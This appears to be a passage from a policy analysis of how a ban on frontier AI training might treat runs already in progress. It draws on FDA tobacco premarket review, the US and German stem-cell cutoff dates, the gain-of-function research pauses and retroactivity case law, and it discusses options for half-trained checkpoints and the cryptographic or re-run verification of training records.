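The court struck down the 2017 guidance because the FDA had no authority to suspend the Act's review and had skipped public consultation. By then the FDA's commissioner had described an "epidemic-level rise" in e-cigarette use among young people.

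Companies again filed at the last moment. CSP Daily News' *FDA Receives More Than 15,000 PMTAs* reports that 14,751 of the year's applications arrived in August and September 2020. They were among filings that covered more than 6.5 million products. Under the Act, changing the nicotine content or any additive makes a new product, so a company with 500 flavours, six strengths and four base liquids would have 12,000 products.

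This time the FDA refused weak applications in bulk. Zeller (2021), in *Perspective*, reports that it used one letter to refuse applications for about 4.5 million products from a single company because they lacked an adequate environmental assessment. The FDA also denied applications for more than 946,000 flavoured products for lack of evidence that the products helped adult smokers. Within a year it had acted on about 93% of the applications, although they covered some 1,800 times as many products as the 2011 reports. That percentage overstates what the FDA achieved, since a best-selling e-cigarette counts the same as a flavour hardly anyone buys.

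The one-year limit did not end these sales either. Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre, wrote that products still under review after September 2021 were on sale unlawfully, but that the agency could not act against every illegal product. By then the FDA had also sent warning letters to 170 firms that had together listed more than 17 million products without filing an application for any of them.

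### A fixed end date and weak enforcement

Some manufacturers had switched to synthetic nicotine and claimed that the Act, which covered products made from tobacco, no longer applied to them. Congress closed this gap in 2022 and set much stricter transition terms. Makers of products already on sale had 30 days to apply for authorisation and could keep selling for another 60 days. After 13 July 2022, selling these products without authorisation was illegal, even if the FDA had not yet looked at the application. A product also got no extra time if the FDA had already refused a version of it made with tobacco nicotine.

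In 2023 the FDA rejected a trade association's request to let such products stay on sale while applications were pending, saying it had no power to permit that. In May 2026 it came close to permitting it. Under *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), the agency generally will not prioritize action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches with pending applications. The policy covers nicotine from any source, so it can apply even to products whose permission Congress ended in July 2022.

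The new policy demands more than the 2011 rule. The company must have filed on or after 4 November 2021, and its application must have passed the FDA's completeness checks. Applications for flavoured e-cigarettes must also contain the data needed to judge the effect on public health. The National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) stresses that the products remain illegal and that companies get no guaranteed protection. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replies that a public list of products the FDA does not plan to pursue will work as permission in practice.

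By July 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarettes and 26 nicotine pouches. Tobacco Reporter's *The FDA’s evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation* (2026) reports that enforcement had already weakened before the new policy, with 65 warning letters so far in 2026, compared with more than 200 by the same point in 2025.

*US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court overturned bulk refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*, the court held that the FDA had in effect made a general rule without consulting the public. A regulator that wants to refuse weak applications quickly therefore needs to set its standards through the proper procedure before the applications arrive.

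### Why companies file thin applications

If filing is enough to keep a product on sale, even an application that is certain to fail can be worth making. A company therefore has reason to apply for every product it might want to sell, before its evidence is ready, and to spend as little as possible on each application.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product earns $100,000 a month, an application costs $20,000, and the regulator decides 50 applications a month in the order they arrive. The table shows what the last company in the queue earns from a product that the regulator will eventually refuse.

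| Applications in the queue | Wait for a decision | Profit before refusal, after the cost of filing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 months | $180,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 months | $1.98 million |
| 3,600 | 72 months | $7.18 million |

Each application lengthens the wait for those behind it. Products stay on sale during the wait, so a longer one makes even a hopeless application more valuable, and companies file more of them. An incomplete application also helps the company, because sales continue while the regulator writes letters and waits for replies.

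The order of review makes this worse. Companies that can't sell until they get a decision will press for one, while those already selling are happy to wait. A regulator that responds to this pressure, as the FDA did, will review provisional products last, even though a public health agency has more reason to review them first because people are already using them.

### The case for provisional permission

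If Congress had banned every newer product in 2009 until the FDA approved it, companies would have lost a lawful trade because the government had not yet hired reviewers or said what an application should contain. The ban would also have removed cigarettes from the market because their makers had made them safer by switching to paper that met fire-safety standards. The FDA says that many of the 1,500 products it dropped from review were cigarettes with only that change.

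Small manufacturers told GAO that they could not afford the clinical trials that a full application might need. If every shop had stopped selling e-cigarettes on the same day, smokers who had switched to them might also have gone back to cigarettes or bought from illegal sellers.

Without provisional permission, applicants bear the losses from a slow regulator and can lose customers to companies that ignore the law. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Very, Very Long Delay the Same Thing* (2013) gives the industry's view that a long enough delay amounts to a ban on products not yet on sale. The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide a full application. In 2026, subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds went to court, claiming that reviews run years past that limit while illegal Chinese products flood the market (Law360, *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*).

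### Licence applications for runs in progress

A frontier regulator could let developers continue their runs while it considered their applications. But a training run takes much less time than a cigarette brand spends on sale. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, which is 60% complete, would need about four more days on a fifth of Colossus 2. Even if the regulator met a 180-day limit, the same chips could perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP before it decided, almost four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

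A refusal would also achieve less for a training run than for a cigarette. When the FDA refuses a cigarette, the company stops selling it and most of the harm from further use stops too. But a developer with provisional permission to train would in practice be able to finish the run, and would still have the model if the regulator then refused the licence.

Pausing the run during the review is less destructive than closing a shop, because the checkpoint survives and the chips can do other work. The developer would still lose time, perhaps a great deal if the regulator was new and short of staff. Sanders and Casar accept that delay in their bill, which pauses training until a new department can issue charters. Someone who thinks the next model is unlikely to be dangerous will find the delay too long, but a safe run can still resume after a late decision, when it would be too late to stop a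 dangerous run that had been allowed to finish.

Provisional permission suits released models better. A developer could keep selling access to an existing model while its application was pending, and withdraw the service if the regulator refused. Customers would not lose access suddenly, and the regulator would have time to decide. This would not work for models whose weights had been published, because the developer could not withdraw them.

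If lawmakers still wanted to let some training continue, they could borrow from the stricter tobacco rules by requiring a complete application, setting an end date the regulator cannot extend, and excluding any run the regulator had already refused under another name. They would also need to cap the compute a developer may add during the review.

The law must also say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. One version of the MIRI draft counts an application as approved if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, so a developer could gain by submitting one too long or confusing to assess in that time. Treating a missed deadline as refusal removes that incentive but lets an underfunded or hostile regulator stop all training by doing nothing. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting a court order the regulator to decide, without letting the court approve the run.

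### When there are only a handful of applicants

More than 500 companies made the 6.5 million products in the second round, according to GovCIO Media's *FDA Responds to Tobacco Application Spikes*. A frontier regulator might have five or ten applicants. It could return an incomplete application the same day and send staff to inspect the rest, so the number of applications should not cause a backlog.

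Developers could still create a backlog by applying for many versions of the same run, as e-cigarette companies did with flavours. A limit of one or two applications per developer would prevent that and make them reveal which runs they valued most.

The order of decisions would matter more for AI than it did for tobacco. In an earlier *Perspective* piece, from February 2021, Zeller explains that the FDA put most e-cigarette manufacturers in random order but set aside staff to review the best-selling products separately. Random order is fair enough among hundreds of small firms, but with five frontier developers, the first to get a licence could finish its model months before its rivals. The regulator would do better to announce all its decisions on the same day.

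With so few applicants, each would also have far more at stake and more to spend on lawyers and lobbying. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the FDA's change of policy in May followed months of complaints about its commissioner from industry lobbyists close to the White House. Some enforcement officials learned of the policy only the night before it was published. A frontier regulator could read every application within weeks and still delay a refusal for years if the applicant had enough influence. If the developer could keep training in the meantime, it would benefit from the delay even if it were eventually refused a licence.

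## Research cutoff dates set without notice

The Tobacco Control Act set its cutoff two years in the past but provisionally allowed newer products. Governments have sometimes restricted research without any such allowance. On the evening of 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the US government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, but only on cells that already existed.

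Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any cell in the body. Obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment. The cells can keep dividing in the laboratory for years, and scientists call the cells descended from one embryo a line.

### The reason for the date

In *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) said that for the existing stem cell lines "the life and death decision has already been made". He wanted scientists to use those lines, but did not want public money to encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. A cutoff even a month later would have given laboratories a reason to destroy more. First Things' *Bush’s Embryonic Stem Cell Decision from Decision Points* quotes Bush's memoir, in which he credits the bioethicist Leon Kass with settling the matter. Kass told him that funding work on existing lines would not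 make the government complicit, as long as Bush reaffirmed the dignity of human life and ruled out money for further destruction.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, needed two attempts to define the qualifying event. On 23 August NIH (2001) referred to cells that "existed as of August 9". Four days later it changed this to lines whose derivation had begun before 9:00 p.m. Eastern time on 9 August, one minute before Bush started speaking.

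NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research on Existing Human Embryonic* (2001) says that derivation begins when a scientist removes the inner cells from the embryo. After that, the embryo cannot develop, so the new wording fitted Bush's moral reasoning better than the old wording did. But it also included attempts that might never produce a usable line.

### From 78 lines to 21

Bush said more than 60 stem cell lines existed. Later that month NIH counted 64, based on what ten laboratories reported about their own cells, and its official registry eventually listed 78. More than a year after the speech, CBS News reported that scientists could get only 11. California Healthline's *Fewer Stem Cell Lines Available for Federally Funded Research Than Expected* describes a later NIH analysis that accounts for all 78.

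| What had become of the line | Number |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn, or failed to grow | 17 |
| Held by foreign laboratories with no interest in shipping it | 31 |
| Duplicate of another line | 7 |
| Unavailable, but might become available | 8 |
| Available | 15 |

Johnson and Williams (2009), in *Stem Cell Research*, put the final number of available stem cell lines at 21, about a quarter of the registry. The most common reason lines were unavailable was that their owners would not share them. An exemption permits people to use something but does not oblige its owner to supply it. The New Atlantis (2006), a journal that broadly supported the policy, conceded that the policy rewarded the researchers who had destroyed embryos first, including companies with patents on the eligible lines.

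Laboratories elsewhere kept making new lines. Johnson and Williams cite a survey that found 414 worldwide by January 2006, so federal money could pay for work on about one in twenty. The old lines were also harder to work with and less genetically stable. Some American groups made new lines with private or state money, but had to build separate laboratories to keep that work apart from their federally funded research.

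Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American science. They counted how often later papers from the United States and other countries cited the main stem-cell papers published before the policy. They then compared the pattern with citations to early papers on RNA interference, another new field that the policy didn't affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then largely recovered.

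Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. Furman and colleagues think that the elite universities found other funding and that the partnerships let Americans contribute through countries with looser rules. The sudden cutoff therefore did the most lasting damage to researchers with the fewest alternatives. The estimate covers the policy as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the shortage of lines from the effect of scientists' worry about what the government would do next.

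Congress twice passed bills to remove the date, and Bush vetoed both. President Obama ended the restriction in March 2009, seven years and seven months after the speech. During that time, nobody could qualify for federal money by destroying another embryo. But the policy did not stop people from using other money to destroy embryos, and they made hundreds of new stem cell lines.

### Germany moves its date

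German law already forbade scientists to derive embryonic stem cells but did not cover imports. The Stem Cell Act banned imports except for research on lines made before 1 January 2002. Parliament debated the act on 30 January that year, and it took effect in July. Christian Today's *German Ethics Body Recommends Easing Stem Cell Law* explains that lawmakers wanted to prevent foreign laboratories from making lines for the German market. American scientists could use newer lines with private money, but German scientists who did so risked up to three years in prison.

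By 2007 German scientists were asking for a later date. *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2007), an opinion from Germany's National Ethics Council (Nationaler Ethikrat), reports that the country produced almost 5% of the world's papers on animal and adult stem cells but only 3 of the 315 on human embryonic stem cells by the end of 2005. The council warned against blaming the cutoff for this, because most foreign research up to then had used old lines that Germans could also import, and German scientists had started later. A more worrying sign was that nobody in Germany had applied to start a new project so far in 2007, while applications were rising elsewhere.

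The council considered three ways to change the rule.

| Change | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Move the date once | Small change that admits most lines in use | The newer lines will become outdated too, so scientists will ask for another move |
| Let the date roll forward, for example to six months before each application | Keeps up with research | Foreign laboratories could make lines for Germany and wait six months |
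| Drop the date and examine each line | Admits lines that nobody in Germany prompted | Hard to prove, and decisions may be inconsistent |

Fourteen of the 24 members preferred to examine each line individually. They argued that foreign laboratories made new lines for their own purposes, regardless of possible German demand, so the fixed date protected hardly any embryos. Their opponents replied that parliament had accepted the old lines only because nobody could undo the destruction of the embryos. If it admitted newer lines, it would be accepting destruction that took place after it had set the cutoff.

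Both camps expected that moving the cutoff date once would lead to calls to move it again. Kollek (2008), in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung „Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes“*, gave a parliamentary committee the same warning. She also advised it to check that the newer stem cell lines existed before changing the law for them. A company in Singapore had announced eight lines suitable for use in patients, but she could find no mention of them in the scientific literature.

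In April 2008 the German parliament chose a one-time change to the cutoff date for imported stem cell lines, moving it to 1 May 2007. A member of parliament had proposed that date after it had already passed, Progress Educational Trust reported, so no laboratory could rush to meet it. The number of lines that Germans could import rose from 40 to 500, according to BioEdge's *Germany liberalises stem cell law*.

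Critics had predicted that Parliament would move the date again, but it had not done so by 2025, 17 years after the first move. However, pressure for a second move had eased because scientists in Japan and the United States had shown in late 2007 how to turn human skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

Expectations that the cutoff date would move again would matter far more under a frontier licensing ban, because the ban would restrict AI developers directly, whereas foreign laboratories could ignore German law. A backdated cutoff reduces q in the condition for rushing to zero only if developers believe the date will hold. With the figures used earlier, once a ban was certain, a developer would gain by finishing a run after the cutoff if it believed there was more than a 10% chance that lawmakers would later move the date to include that run.

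### The pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014 the US government announced an immediate pause on new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Federal agencies usually pay research grants in yearly instalments, so a laboratory that carried on could not count on its next payment.

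NIH stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, so a nearly finished project had no better claim to an exception than one that had just begun. MERS was still spreading in the Middle East, and scientists argued that the pause had stopped work needed to test treatments. At least one coronavirus study that began before the pause also continued with NIH's approval, according to the 2015 paper that reported its results.

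The pause had no end date. It was to last until the government had assessed the risks and written a policy, which took three years and two months. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a committee in the health department began to review such proposals before they were funded. The committee approved two influenza projects in 2018, but the public learned of this only when the magazine *Science* reported it the following year. Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause work until officials had written rules, and the virus pause suggests that writing them could take much longer than a developer can afford to keep its chips idle.

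In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that would take effect a year later, on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days. Under the order, agencies had to stop funding dangerous experiments of this type in countries such as China and Iran, and suspend those they funded elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus.

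NIH gave institutions until 30 June to search their projects for work that met the definition, and by July it had moved to suspend dozens of projects. The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed in early September without one. Institutions had spent a year preparing for the earlier policy, so notice was of limited use to them.

In the American cases, the government was mainly deciding how to spend its own money. *Stem Cell Research Funding*, published in The New Atlantis, points out that nobody has a right to federal funding. A frontier ban would restrict what companies do with their own chips, so courts would review it more closely.

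### How far the law lets governments backdate

Suppose US lawmakers announce a ban on 1 March and set the cutoff for exemptions on the same day. The law takes effect on 1 September. A developer begins a run on 15 March and finishes it in June, while such training is still legal.

| What the law does about the model | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|
| Imprisons the developer's managers for the training | Unconstitutional, because the training was legal at the time |
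| Forbids further training and use from September | Probably lawful, though the developer might claim compensation |
| Taxes the developer's gains since March | Probably lawful if Congress says so clearly and acts quickly |

The US Constitution forbids laws that punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. For civil laws, the main precedent is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the source of Shavell's quotation about settled expectations. Barbara Landgraf had sued her employer over sexual harassment and lost. While she was appealing, Congress passed a law that let victims claim damages, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it to her case.

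Under *Landgraf*, a court first asks whether Congress clearly said that a law applies to past conduct. If Congress didn't, the court asks whether the law would take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that the law applies only to the future. The Court added that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets plans people made under the old rules. A ban on training after 1 September would therefore probably not be retroactive, even if it stopped a run that began in March.

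Courts give Congress more freedom with taxes. An October 1986 law accidentally offered a large estate-tax deduction to anyone who sold shares to an employee ownership plan. That December, Jerry Carlton, who was managing an estate, bought shares for $11.2 million and sold them to such a plan for $10.6 million. He accepted the loss because the deduction would save the estate $2.5 million in tax. A year later, Congress limited the deduction to shares the deceased had owned, and backdated the change to October 1986.

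In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a retroactive tax change even though Carlton had relied on the law as written. Congress had a reasonable purpose, since the mistake in the original law could have cost billions of dollars, and the change reached back only a little over a year. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wrote that a much longer reach would raise serious doubts. The decision gives some support to charging developers for models they finish after lawmakers announce a ban. It gives less support to taking the models away, because the case concerned a tax.

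EU law has a stricter default rule. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Racke* (1979) that a measure normally can't take effect before it is published. The court allowed an exception when the measure's purpose requires an earlier date and the measure respects the legitimate expectations of those affected. The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who reasonably relied on the law or on official assurances.

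A company can't rely on the principle if it merely hoped the rules would stay the same, or if a prudent business would have seen the change coming. After months of public debate, developers would find it hard to argue that a frontier ban was unforeseeable. They would have a better case if an existing law promised to protect work in progress. In *Sofrimport* (1990), the Court ruled for a French importer whose apples were at sea when the European Commission suspended imports from Chile. It did so because EU rules had required the Commission to consider goods in transit.

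### Fairness and credibility

How unfair a backdated cutoff is depends largely on what must have happened by that date for a run to be exempt. If lawmakers announce a ban on 1 March and exempt every run that has started by then, a developer that starts on 2 March has had a warning. If they exempt only finished runs, a developer that began in January and is still training loses its run without a chance to adjust. NIH's revised stem-cell rule exempted work that had already started, which made it fairly mild for a rule without notice.

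Exempting runs based on when training started works better with a backdated cutoff than with a future one, because developers who hear of the rule can no longer start a run just to qualify. But it would still exempt runs that had barely begun, just as NIH's stem cell registry included derivations that never produced a usable line, and one of those runs could be the largest of all. Lawmakers could limit each exempt run to the compute its developer had planned before the announcement, if contracts or earlier reports to a regulator documented the plan.

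A backdated cutoff can also damage a government's credibility if the law never follows. Developers would have to act on a date in a press release, perhaps for years. In 2013 a new Australian government found 92 tax and pension changes that its predecessors had announced but never enacted. If a legislature announces cutoffs and then drops them, developers will learn to keep training until a law has passed. The announcement could lapse if the legislature had not voted within, say, six months.

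Backdating can punish people who did what the government wanted. In the late 1970s the European Community paid dairy farmers to stop selling milk for five years. In 1984 it introduced milk quotas based on each farmer's production in an earlier year, which in the Netherlands was usually 1983. A Dutch farmer called Mulder got no quota because his agreement had kept him from selling milk that year. The Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that this breached his legitimate expectations.

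A developer that paused a large run for safety reasons, as company leaders have discussed doing, could lose out in the same way if the law exempted only runs under way on some past date. Developers would then have a reason not to pause while a ban was possible. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating a paused run as still in progress if the developer had told a regulator about the pause when it began.

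## What can be done with a half-trained model

If a run counts as in progress, lawmakers must still decide what its developer may do with it. The law could require the developer to delete the partly trained model or seal it away. It could let the developer continue the run up to a limit, or finish it without releasing the result. The developer could also hand the run to a licensed project.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6 × 400 billion × 50 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 35 days on 100,000 chips at the speeds assumed earlier. On the cutoff date, the developer declares the run 40% complete, so it has used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 14 days and has 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP left.

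### What stopping costs

For training to resume smoothly, a checkpoint has to hold more than the weights. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking that a training run took place, each checkpoint also includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that sets how far to move each weight. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, so the checkpoint stores three numbers per weight. At four bytes a number, a checkpoint for the example's 400 billion weights would take up 4.8 terabytes. The developer also needs the training code, the data and a record of how far through the data the run had got.

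None of this decays, so training can in principle resume months or years later. New chips or software might cause small numerical differences, and the engineers who knew the run may have left. The larger loss is that the run goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, then after about five and a half months a fresh run would need only 60% of the original compute. That is as much as it would take to finish a run stopped at 40%. A run stopped at 90% would take less compute to finish than to replace for about two years.

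The developer could extend those times by using some of the new methods in the rest of the old run. A ban that also restricted research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would slow the improvement in methods, so stopped runs would stay valuable for longer.

For a leading developer, losing its place in the market would probably matter more than losing the compute already spent. The example run has used 33 million chip-hours, which would cost $67 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX every two days.

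A partly trained model can also be useful without further training. Anthropic says it used no more than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, and the example run has already used almost half of that. Its model would perform worse than this comparison suggests, because it has had no post-training and has missed the end of pretraining, when developers usually improve a model by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that Anthropic used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 inside the company during late-stage training. Those snapshots were nearly complete, so they are only weak evidence about a run stopped at 40%.

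### Five options for the run

| Option | Compute added after the cutoff | Who can use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | Nobody, if every copy is gone |
| Seal | None | Nobody until the ban ends |
| Finish up to a limit | Up to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer and its customers |
| Finish without release | Up to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer, or only its supervisors |
| Hand over | As much as the project chooses | The licensed project |

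Deleting a half-trained model mainly benefits rivals that already have finished models. It would also benefit the public if the ban is meant to last for decades, since nobody could resume the run. But inspectors can't prove that every copy is gone, and a developer facing a deletion order has a strong reason to keep one. Developers close to finishing would rush to finish, because they could keep only a finished model. Deletion also destroys evidence, so a regulator would have to check the run's history first.

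Under the second option, a custodian would hold the encrypted checkpoint. The developer, the regulator and, under a treaty, a rival government could each hold part of the key, so none could decrypt the checkpoint alone. The MIRI draft has no such scheme, but the agency that Scher and colleagues propose would already need secure storage for the checkpoints it collects.

Sealing preserves the developer's investment, so the developer has less reason to cheat. However, it secures only the stored copy, and another could exist elsewhere. A custodian holding several companies' checkpoints would also be an obvious target for thieves. If the ban collapsed, everyone with a sealed checkpoint could resume training almost at once, which is the kind of preparation Finke worries about. Developers might also start large runs before the cutoff just to have something to seal, though the reward would be distant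 and uncertain.

The third option, finishing up to a limit, benefits the developer and its customers but may produce the model the ban was meant to prevent. Lawmakers could set the limit below the planned compute, for instance by allowing another 10% of the compute already spent (4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the example). That would probably be enough to finish pretraining early and add some post-training, giving the developer a usable model with less than half the planned compute. The allowance would still be 48 times the post-training cap in the MIRI draft.

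If the limit depends on the developer's plan, developers will declare large plans. If it depends on compute already used, they will try to use more before the cutoff, unless lawmakers backdate the cutoff. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose offline licensing, under which chips would need a new licence to keep working after a set amount of use. They acknowledge that some of the hardware for such controls isn't ready, so at first inspectors would have to count chip-hours instead.

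Supervised completion without release would show the government what such a model can do. Supervisors could test checkpoints and stop the run if they found something worrying, but tests on a model without post-training may miss abilities that appear later. The finished weights would also be worth stealing. The developer would have to spend another $100 million on compute, at the same assumed price, with no sales to cover it. It would do so only if it expected to release the model eventually or use it internally. If the law ruled out both, developers would have little reason to rush to start runs before the ban, but few would volunteer to finish them under supervision.

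Handing the half-trained model to a licensed or joint international project would give that project a head start. It would also save some of the money already spent, as navies did when they turned half-built battleships into aircraft carriers. The remaining risk would depend on how well the project is run, since the project could go on to train a larger model.

Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation. They are discussing chips, but a developer could make a similar claim for a checkpoint. If the government paid the $67 million the training had cost, a developer would gain nothing by starting a run in order to sell it. If it paid what the finished model might have earned, perhaps billions, developers would have good reason to start one. Paying nothing would also remove that incentive, but the project would need the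 developer's code, data and engineers, and the developer is more likely to help willingly if it is paid.

A joint project also couldn't simply merge several half-trained models of different designs. It would have to pick one, so each developer would want its run to be the furthest along. If the project took a year to set up, it might gain little from a checkpoint unless that model was nearly complete. The developers' staff and chips could be more useful to it than their checkpoints.

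Sealing seems the best default under a strict ban. It adds no compute and leaves the final decision open, and deletion offers little extra safety that inspectors can confirm. Someone who expects the ban to break down within a few months could reasonably prefer deletion, because sealed checkpoints would be most useful then.

### Keeping a record of a training run

Whichever option lawmakers choose, they need to know which runs existed on the cutoff date and how far each had got. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of using a training record for this purpose, adapting an earlier method for proving who had trained a model.

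In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps a transcript of each run's settings, its data in order of use, and regular checkpoints. The regulator receives only hashes, which are short codes computed from these files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The chips also save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, which ties the transcript to computation the chips actually performed.

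To let inspectors check the transcript, the developer loads the files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors choose a few stretches of training, rerun each from its starting checkpoint, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. They don't need to see the weights or data.

A regulator would combine this with an inventory of declared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators keep a register of chip use and account for enough chip-hours to rule out a large hidden run. Many proposals still omit such measures. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

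### Checking a run declared at 40%

Suppose the plan in the example has a million training steps of 50 million tokens each, and the developer files a fingerprint with a third party every 100 steps. If the declaration is true, the regulator should find the following:

| Evidence | Expected on the cutoff date |
|---|---|
| Training log | 400,000 steps and 20 trillion tokens |
| Chip records | 33 million chip-hours |
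| Power records | About 33 gigawatt-hours, at 1 kilowatt a chip |
| Lodged fingerprints | 4,000, with dates spread over 14 days |

Chip and power records give only a rough estimate of how far a run has progressed. The example assumes that the chips operate at 40% of their theoretical maximum. If the true figure were 30%, the same chip-hours would have completed 30% of the planned training, and if it were 50%, they would have completed half. The chips might also have spent part of the time serving customers or training something else.

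Re-running parts of the training can narrow this down. The regulator could pick 40 of the 4,000 stretches at random (1% of the work) and repeat them in about 14 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the sample would have a more than 98% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to about a third, but an error that small would hardly change the run's status.

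The developer mustn't know in advance which stretches the regulator will pick, so *SciCheck* draws them using random numbers generated only after the developer has submitted its fingerprints. Keeping all 4,000 checkpoints would take 19,200 terabytes, so the system makes its draw at regular intervals, after which the developer can delete everything that wasn't chosen. With daily draws, the example would need about 1,400 terabytes at a time, plus space for the chosen stretches.

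But the regulator has to set this up before the run starts. A backdated cutoff could apply to runs for which nobody has lodged fingerprints, and the regulator would then have only the logs and checkpoints the developer happened to keep. Lawmakers who might want to backdate a cutoff should therefore require training records well before they propose a ban.

Inspectors also can't expect an exact match. *OVIG* (2026) explains that training systems tuned for speed rarely produce identical results twice. Its method compares gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) and allows for normal variation. This tolerance would fail honest developers if it were too strict and let false records through if it were too loose.

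The newest tests are encouraging but small. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that signs a record of every update during training and replays about 1% of the updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it caught nearly all training-data changes large enough to have a meaningful effect. In the main tests on the larger models, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

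Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%, so they may be reluctant to accept 19%, which would lengthen the example's run from 35 days to 41. The example's model is also 200 times the size of the largest model tested, and nobody yet knows how the overhead would change at that scale. The practical version of the system assumes that developers can't tamper with a record-keeping program on their own machines, which is a strong assumption when the developer is a government.

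Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace re-running. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs about a particular checkpoint. Step-by-step proofs remain far too slow. One system needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Even at that speed, proving the example's 400,000 steps would take more than 11 years.

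Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a checkpoint predicts text that an auditor chooses after the developer has locked in the weights. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of training. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds on a 512-token text. A regulator could use such a proof to check whether a checkpoint performs about as well as expected 40% of the way through training, but not to learn how the developer trained the model.

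### What the records leave uncertain

All these checks concern the work already done, but whether a run is 40% complete also depends on its planned length. Twenty trillion tokens would be 40% of a 50-trillion-token run or 20% of a 100-trillion-token one. If the law lets developers finish the runs they planned, they have a reason to exaggerate the planned length.

Shavit suggests that developers file fingerprints of their settings and data before training begins. This works for pretraining but is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of the data during training. If a developer has no evidence from before the announcement, lawmakers could base its limit on the compute it has already used.

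Developers might also exaggerate their progress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining re-runs with an account of all the developer's computing, which limits how much computing the developer could use to produce a false record. This works only if the account includes nearly all of the developer's chips.

Finding undeclared runs is a separate task. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed 10 million chips, all registered and able to log their activity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Many existing chips may also lack the necessary security features.

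### Finished models that are not yet public

A ban on training alone would leave developers free to use finished models internally, as they already do before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic says in its risk report that people give the model more autonomy than any previous model.

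AI research is the most sensitive use. A developer could use an unreleased model to look for better training methods, then apply them to models below the compute threshold or save them until the ban ends. It could also train a smaller model on the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would keep their large models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Distillation would remain legal as long as each smaller run stayed below the threshold, unless the ban specifically covered it.

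Existing and proposed laws offer an incomplete model for controlling internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would be enforceable only once a company released a system externally. Pistillo considers it unclear how far the EU AI Act applies to internal use, partly because the Act has exceptions for scientific research and pre-release development.

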